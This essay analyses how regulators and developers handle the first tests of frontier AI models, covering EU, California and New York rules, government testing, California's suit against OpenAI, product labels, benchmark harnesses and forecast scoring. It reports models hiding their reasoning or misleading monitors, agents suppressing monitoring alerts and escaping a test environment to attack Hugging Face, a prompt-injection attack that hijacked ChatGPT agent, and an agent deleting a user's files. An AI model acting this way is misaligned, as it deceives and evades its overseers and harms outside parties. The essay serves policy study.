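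Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that some unreleased models are too dangerous to release, according to a late 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their examples, but the claims about hidden reasoning fit what OpenAI has published about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

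An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is true, so withholding a model from customers needs its own justification if employees keep using it.

The companies could answer the charge about profit with evidence they already have. OpenAI could publish how GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests of staying within scope and reporting honestly. If GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld, did clearly worse than the two models it released, outsiders would have good reason to believe that OpenAI had applied a real standard for release.

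## What laws and regulators require before a first test

Lawmakers have mostly let developers decide whether to go ahead, but increasingly require them to explain that decision to someone outside the company. Few of the rules make developers of frontier models wait for a response before proceeding.

| Regime | What the developer must explain | To whom and when | If the evidence is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
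| EU Code of Practice | Why the model's risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market | The developer adds a safety margin |
| Article 60 of the EU's AI Act | How it will test a high-risk system on people | A national authority, before the test | The trial stays short and its outcomes reversible |
| California's SB 53 | How it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public, at deployment; a state office, for internal use | The developer must not mislead anyone about the risk |
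| Testing by the US and UK institutes | Whatever it agrees to share | Government testers, before or after release | The developer still decides |
| White House accord | Its safety controls | Outside assessors, on terms it negotiates | Nothing in the accord is enforceable |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing in another way that they comply. The Code's provisions on severe risks are in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which CSET considered the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

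Before a model goes on the market, a company that has signed the Code must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached.

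The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company can show external validity by documenting how its test environment differs from real conditions. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can give the estimate as a word such as "moderate", so two companies could give the same answer and mean very different things.

The Code deals with weak evidence mainly by requiring a safety margin. Signatories must allow for the model's abilities improving after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its best performance, and people getting around its safeguards. They may also have to allow for the accuracy of similar past assessments, which could greatly change the margin. For example, one of OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour was so wrong that a margin based on the typical error would have been far too small. The company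 chooses the size of the margin and must justify it.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. The report justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. Before the general release of its browser agent, for instance, Anthropic might have named a rise in successful attacks as one such condition. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can look at what the model did as well as its score.

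The AI Office does not have to approve anything, however. It receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. During development, the company has to keep assessing risks through lighter tests, but it does not have to send the report before staff start using a model or before a dangerous evaluation. The Code would therefore not have required a report to the AI Office before the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

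After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory has five days to make an initial report, starting when it learns that its model was involved. For the breaches that Anthropic found in its old records, the five days would have started months after the first attack. To limit such delays, the Code requires signatories to set up ways of tracking incidents in advance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets both the Code and California law, shows how much room the rules leave. OpenAI cites its precautionary decisions about thresholds as an example of a safety margin, which is reasonable. But its public framework sets no levels for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. That may be true, since manipulation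 depends on how people respond, but without published levels the public can't see what result would stop a release.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models, including by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion could pay up to $5 million a day.

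### Trials on people in Europe

Article 60 of the AI Act comes closer to the ethical conditions for a first test. It covers trials of certain high-risk systems in real conditions, such as software that ranks job applicants. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists the requirements. A national authority must approve the company's plan for the trial. The trial may last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must report serious incidents and pay for any damage.

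Approval may count as granted if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. Suppose an authority has two specialists who each need ten working days to examine a plan. They can examine about four plans in 30 days, and a fifth could go ahead without anyone having read it.

People who take part must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the list of what the company must tell them, including the purpose of the trial, how long it will last, any possible inconvenience and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The list doesn't include the results of earlier tests or how reliable those results are. A job applicant could therefore give valid consent without knowing that the software had never handled a CV like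 hers. The Act exempts law enforcement from seeking consent where doing so would make the test impossible.

The company must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. This is a good safeguard when the evidence is weak, because it limits the harm from unpredicted errors. Software that recommends candidates to a recruiter can meet this condition more easily, because the recruiter can reconsider an application. Software that sends rejection letters by itself would have more trouble, since the applicant may have accepted another job before anybody notices the mistake.

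Regulatory sandboxes offer closer supervision. These are programmes in which a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's guidance, not the software sandboxes that confine an agent's code. The regulator and the company agree on a plan, and the regulator can suspend testing if a serious risk can't be reduced. At the end, the regulator writes a report on what the company learned. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines, which gives it a reason to tell the regulator about problems, but it remains liable for damage to others.

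### Why the trial rules mostly miss frontier models

Article 60 applies to AI systems with particular high-risk uses, listed in an annex to the Act. A general-purpose model has no single use, and many products built on it have uses that aren't on the list. A pilot of the imagined email agent would probably fall outside Article 60, while a pilot that used the same model to rank job applicants would fall within it. The email agent could do more damage, but the rules depend on what the system is for.

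The Act also exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but a laboratory evaluation is not meant to take place in those conditions. If the model escapes, it affects companies outside the laboratory without anyone having planned a trial, obtained consent or made the outcomes reversible. The duties on frontier models partly fill this gap, but they concern the developer's assessment of risk and give the people affected no right to refuse.

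The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list the trial rules among the deferred dates. A company may therefore be able to sell a recruitment tool for most of 2027 without meeting the requirements that a trial would help it prepare for, although other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

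The Omnibus also added *Article 60a*, which lets a country allow real-world tests of AI in another group of regulated products, including cars, trains and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, these provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. The company must agree on a plan with the authority, and the rule that treats the authority's silence as approval doesn't carry over. Article 60a still requires consent and a time limit, but it doesn't require outcomes to be reversible, presumably because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. Without that requirement, trials in which a mistake could kill somebody depend more on how well the regulator understands the plan.

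EU countries originally had until August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the new deadline is 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may run a sandbox for the whole EU. Small and medium-sized companies will have priority in the EU-wide sandbox, so it may do little for the large developers that make most frontier models.

### California, New York and Illinois

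California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. By the time a company deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it.

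SB 53 also covers internal use, where many first tests take place. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models, normally every three months, so staff could use a new model for weeks before the state hears about it. Giving a model to an outside partner mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger the public report either.

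The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This could discourage developers from claiming more than their tests show. A company that claims its evaluations ruled out a danger, as Meta did about cyberattacks before the law took effect, might have to show that the evaluations were capable of doing so, whereas a company that writes "we could not rule this out" is unlikely to break the rule. But if the danger was absent anyway, as in Meta's case, a regulator would find it hard to prove that the company's conclusion had misled anyone.

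SB 53 enforces a framework that the company wrote itself, so a vague framework is harder to break. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports an early dispute in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny for a company that investors value at more than $1 trillion, although a public finding that it had misled people about safety could cost it much more in lost business.

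New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and followed California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The ban would have forced a regulator or court to decide how much risk is reasonable when nobody can measure it well, a decision the final version leaves to the developer.

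Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about independent audits of models before deployment. Between 62% and 87% agreed that such audits would reduce risk, depending on the risk in question, and 98% thought they were technically feasible. These are opinions rather than measured effects, and they concern audits in which outsiders get enough access to test the model. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

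### Government testers without a veto

US government testing of frontier models began with voluntary agreements. NIST, the federal standards agency, announced the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI through its AI Safety Institute. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT agent, later found two security flaws in the released version. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but on further analysis it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent's instructions. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

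The government's experts found a serious weakness that the company had missed, but only after release. They had nearly dismissed it. A regulator with less time or skill might have reported two harmless flaws and approved the product.

The UK's AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, before and after release. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including ways to get dangerous material past the filters, and OpenAI repaired or retrained parts of the system in response.

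By the end of the testing, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. Repeated testing gives better evidence than a single test because the testers could try again after each repair. But it doesn't show how much the model would help someone who got through, and the published account comes from the company being tested.

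Neither institute could have stopped these releases under the voluntary arrangements. They had influence because they found faults that OpenAI wanted to fix. That works well for a bug that takes a day to fix, but not as well when the evidence suggests waiting six months. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through CAISI, because no state can fully match its expertise and access. The argument about expertise is persuasive, but a national testing body would still need a rule for what happens when its results are bad or inconclusive.

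The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised before the signing to bring in such assessors, so it is hard to tell what the accord added. The accord does not require companies to wait for the assessors' results.

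### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first brought by a state over the cyberattacks by the company's models. The suit relies on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community.

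California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed test environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also claims that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents and accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. The state wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices.

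OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

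OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable. But foreseeing that an agent might get online is different from foreseeing that hundreds of agents would spend days attacking another company, and the court may have to decide how specific the warning had to be. Similar failures at other laboratories give OpenAI only a limited defense, because Anthropic and AISI discovered most of theirs after the Hugging Face attack, and because a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

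The suit may also affect what companies publish. The complaint cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid reports become evidence against the companies that write them, their lawyers will want the reports to disclose less. To make companies less afraid to report, the EU's Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California could reasonably answer that it can't excuse a dangerous test just because the company later described it honestly. A court could hold the company responsible for the harm and still count prompt disclosure in its favour when setting penalties.

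The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, when the company was evaluating it internally. The distinction matters because most of the new duties to publish or report take effect at release, so they would have come too late for Hugging Face.

### Disclosure, audits and permission

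These rules differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a test is safe. In the worked case, the developer's estimate of the chance of a hazard was too high to justify release. Under a pure disclosure rule, the developer could publish the estimate and release the model anyway. If the developer needed permission and the regulator applied the same calculation, it would have to wait for better evidence. It would also have a strong reason to understate its estimate, so the regulator would need a way to check it.

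Disclosure requires the least work from a regulator at first, because the developer writes the report and can publish it before any official has read it. But someone with expertise has to notice what the report leaves out. A low score may reassure a reader who lacks the technical training to ask how many attempts the model had. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office.

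Audits move much of the technical work to outsiders, who can see material that a company won't publish. The regulator still has to decide which auditors are qualified, what they must be allowed to see and whether they depend too much on the companies that pay them. It also needs to know how often auditors catch real problems, because a clean report from one who misses most hazards can't justify release. Regulators could estimate this roughly by giving auditors systems with planted faults.

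Requiring permission demands the most of a regulator, as the comparison with drug approval suggested. The regulator has to understand the evidence, set a standard and defend any refusal against a company that knows far more about its model. Preparing for this can take a long time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing products among the reasons for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. A regulator that isn't ready may block useful trials by refusing every application, or approve applications it hasn't had time to read.

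Regulators could require permission only for the tests where a mistake would be hardest to undo. A pilot with willing users, reversible outcomes and a low spending limit could go ahead after disclosure. If a model might break out of its test environment, regulators could require outside network engineers to check the isolation before the evaluation starts. Government bodies that run such tests should have to pass the same check, given AISI's own incidents.

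## How likely success is forecast and announced

Developers that can proceed without permission still tell users, investors and the public what to expect. Much of what they say is too vague to be proved wrong. KBC, carrying a BBC report, says that Anthropic planned to warn investors that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no outcome could contradict. Officials accept similar vagueness. The EU's Code lets developers give the probability of a harm as a word such as "moderate", and developers can most easily obey California's ban on misleading statements by making no specific predictions.

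### What "experimental" tells a user

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) called the product "still in its early stages" and warned that it could make mistakes. It also said that prompt injection could make the agent share private data, and that the overall risk was higher than with the company's earlier web agent. It advised users to disconnect any account a task didn't need. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse bank transfers.

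The same announcement told users "you're always in control" and suggested letting the agent read their calendars and buy their groceries. According to PC Gamer, Sam Altman called the agent "cutting edge and experimental" and said he would not yet use it for high-stakes purposes or with a lot of personal information. The announcement made the agent sound more dependable than Altman did. Neither statement included how often attacks succeeded, a figure Anthropic published for its own browser agent a month later.

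In January 2026, Anthropic launched a "research preview" of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer. Willison notes that only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it at first. That kept the group small, but it selected people by what they could afford. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented Cowork as a simpler way for "anyone – not just developers" to work with Claude.

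Anthropic publicly warned that agent safety was "still an active area of development" and advised users to take precautions, according to Fortune (2026). But Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports the security firm PromptArmor's complaint that Cowork had a flaw first found in another Anthropic product in October 2025. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it and had told users to keep sensitive files away from the agent. Reworked adds that Anthropic asked users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

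A label helps people consent if it gives them information that could change whether or how they use the product. Advice to keep tax records out of a folder does this because anybody can follow it. Advice to watch for signs of prompt injection mostly shifts responsibility to users when the product is for non-developers, since few of them would recognise the signs. A warning about a known flaw also shifts responsibility if the developer could have fixed it more easily than thousands of users could work around it.

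A product labelled "experimental" is a real experiment if the developer treats it as one, for example by capping the number of users, setting a date to review the results and compensating people for damage. If the product has the same permissions as a finished one and the developer accepts no more responsibility for it, the label mainly protects the developer.

### Whether people act on warnings and promises

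There is little evidence that such statements change behaviour, and most of it is indirect. Reworked reports that Cowork deleted 11 gigabytes of a user's files while the user was filming a first-impressions video, so warnings don't stop everyone from giving a new agent access to files they could lose. We can't tell from one incident how many other people were more careful.

Surveys of public attitudes don't isolate the effect of warnings about AI. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which the typical forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Public warnings had evidently not made AI a leading concern, but people can distrust a technology and still worry more about other problems, such as rent. METR's trial of programmers suggests that promises about AI may be hard to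 correct, because the participants still believed it had saved them time even though it had slowed them down.

A developer could measure the effect of a label during a launch by showing half of its new users the words "research preview" and the other half the success rate of attacks in its own tests. Both groups would have the same safeguards. The developer could then compare how many people in each group connected a bank account or a folder of medical records.

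### Two scores for the same model

Even an exact number can create the wrong expectation. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score compares a model's efficiency with that of people, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

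| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to carry forward | Its hidden reasoning, condensed when the game runs long |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| What the score supports | Comparing different companies' models under the same minimal conditions | Predicting how Astra will do on such games with the features OpenAI designed for it |

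Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for the second set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent use these settings, so the higher score is more relevant to people who use those products.

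OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned only in a footnote that the settings differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison. Readers would have thought the score had risen thirteenfold. With the same harness for both models, it still rose eightfold.

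Which score to use depends on the decision. A business whose software discards the model's reasoning after each step should expect a result closer to the lower score. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should start from the higher one, because an attacker will choose whichever set-up works best. Neither score predicts how often Astra will succeed at open-ended work. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals. It also says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with the conditions labelled, and developers could do the same in their announcements.

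### How forecasts have fared

Outside forecasters have a longer public record than developers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Across four questions about AI benchmarks and contests, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

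The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 that included a benchmark of hard programming problems. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from spring 2026 that asked about the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time.

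| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on the programming benchmark in 2026 | 14% | Not reported | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
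| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't underestimate every technology. Some of the AI results are also less precise than they look. A reader noted in a comment that the programming result came from a set of only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and each extra problem added almost seven percentage points.

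Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own as a panel member. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He judged that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

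AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting four of five settled predictions as missed, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But this unsigned website selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it can't show how reliable company leaders are in general. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Because it included numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%.

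People can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate what a model will do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined figures on real tasks inside Google and OpenAI. After he adjusted for faulty tasks and tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A developer that correctly predicts its model's benchmark score may therefore still be badly wrong about how a pilot will go.

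The choice of outcome also matters when forecasting danger. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "High". OpenAI did, which makes the forecast look too low, but it first raised the rating as a precaution. Because the question was about the company's decision, a forecaster could have judged the model correctly and still not expected the higher rating.

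In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. A developer should therefore publish the median of several people's estimates alongside a simple extrapolation, instead of its chief executive's opinion. The institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risk, so a good record of predicting benchmark results doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

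The most useful forecasts before a first test are conditional. They estimate, for example, how likely serious harm is if the model passes a given evaluation. METR (2025) ran a small pilot of this kind with the institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical evaluation results. AI systems may eventually produce such forecasts cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

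### Writing an expectation that can fail

A checkable expectation has five parts. The table applies them to the imagined pilot of an agent that handles people's email and payments.

| Part | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "It takes care of your admin" | The agent completes at least 90% of its tasks without needing correction |
| Probability | "We are confident" | 70% |
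| Population | "Our users" | The 500 pilot customers, using the version with a $200 payment limit |
| Date | "Soon" | By the end of the six-week pilot |
| Failure | "We will keep improving it" | Any result below 90%, or a pilot that the company halts early |

The company needs a separate forecast for harm, such as a 3% chance that the agent costs somebody outside the pilot more than $200. Otherwise it could report success because the agent finished its tasks, even if the agent sent payments to the wrong people.

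Small changes in wording can alter what a probability means. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on one panel question after critics objected to how it had presented the answers. The question had asked people to predict how others would judge something, rather than how likely they themselves thought an event was. A developer's forecast that "experts will consider the pilot safe" could similarly be read as a forecast that the pilot will be safe.

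### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the company gives a 70% chance of success and the pilot succeeds, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the pilot fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The result of one pilot would not show whether a 70% forecast of success was good. Even when such forecasts are exactly right, about three in every ten trials will fail. Suppose the true chance is 70% and another company claims 90%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the pilot succeeds, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast. If the pilot fails, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49. The exaggerated forecast therefore has a 70% chance of looking better after a single trial.

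Over many trials, honesty wins. The average scores are

honest: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

boastful: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Forecasters use this scoring rule because forecasting the true probability gives the lowest average score. But the difference of 0.04 is small compared with the luck in each result, so it would take about 165 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

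Organisations that rank forecasters use similar or larger samples. The Forecasting Research Institute requires at least 225 resolved questions for even a preliminary ranking on its forecasting benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues used 1,417 questions to detect differences of 0.004 (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026).

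No developer will run 165 first tests of major capabilities. A developer can learn sooner how accurate its forecasts are by making many smaller forecasts about each test, as OpenAI did when it registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at GPT-5.4's results. Forecasts about one release tend to go wrong together, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent trials. Developers could also pool their records if they agreed on how to word the questions.

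The Brier score works poorly for rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a company that forecasts 1% will have an average score of 0.0099, and one that forecasts zero will have 0.01. Very few forecasting records would be long enough to tell the two companies apart. The logarithmic penalty that OpenAI used for its simulation works better here because it is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happened.

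### Promising too much and warning too much

Overstated promises harm people who plan around them. Suppose an employer adopting the agent can keep its existing system as a backup for 20 units, and would lose 100 if the agent failed without one. At a 70% chance of success, the expected loss without a backup is 30, so the backup is worth paying for. If an overstated promise leads the employer to believe the chance is 90%, it will expect to lose only 10 and drop the backup.

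Overstating a model's danger can lead people to dismiss later warnings. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 and Anthropic about Mythos, and each later released the model or a version of it. Someone who remembers only that may conclude that the next warning is publicity. That would be premature, since the precautions may have prevented the harm. Developers make this mistake more likely when they don't say what they expect to happen without the precautions.

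By late 2026, some warnings included a timeframe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who fear such risks. It reports that the most influential new evidence was METR's review of Anthropic's progress, and that Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't fully check this evidence.

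If the six months pass quietly, what people should conclude depends on what probability "reasonable" meant. Someone who had thought the true risk was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 48%. If the two options had been 90% and 1%, their confidence in the 90% figure should fall from 50% to about 9%. Without a number, the person who gave the warning can later claim to have meant a small chance, while critics can call it a confident prediction.

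The expert panel's forecasts don't show whether company leaders overstate the danger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply, but the panel has since underestimated several measures of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes that expert surveys can be skewed by how questions are framed, who takes part and any figure that respondents see first.

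A developer that holds back a model could keep its next warning credible by estimating how likely serious harm is with the delay and without it, and by saying what evidence would lead it to release the model. If that evidence then led it to release the model, people could see that the warning had been conditional from the start.
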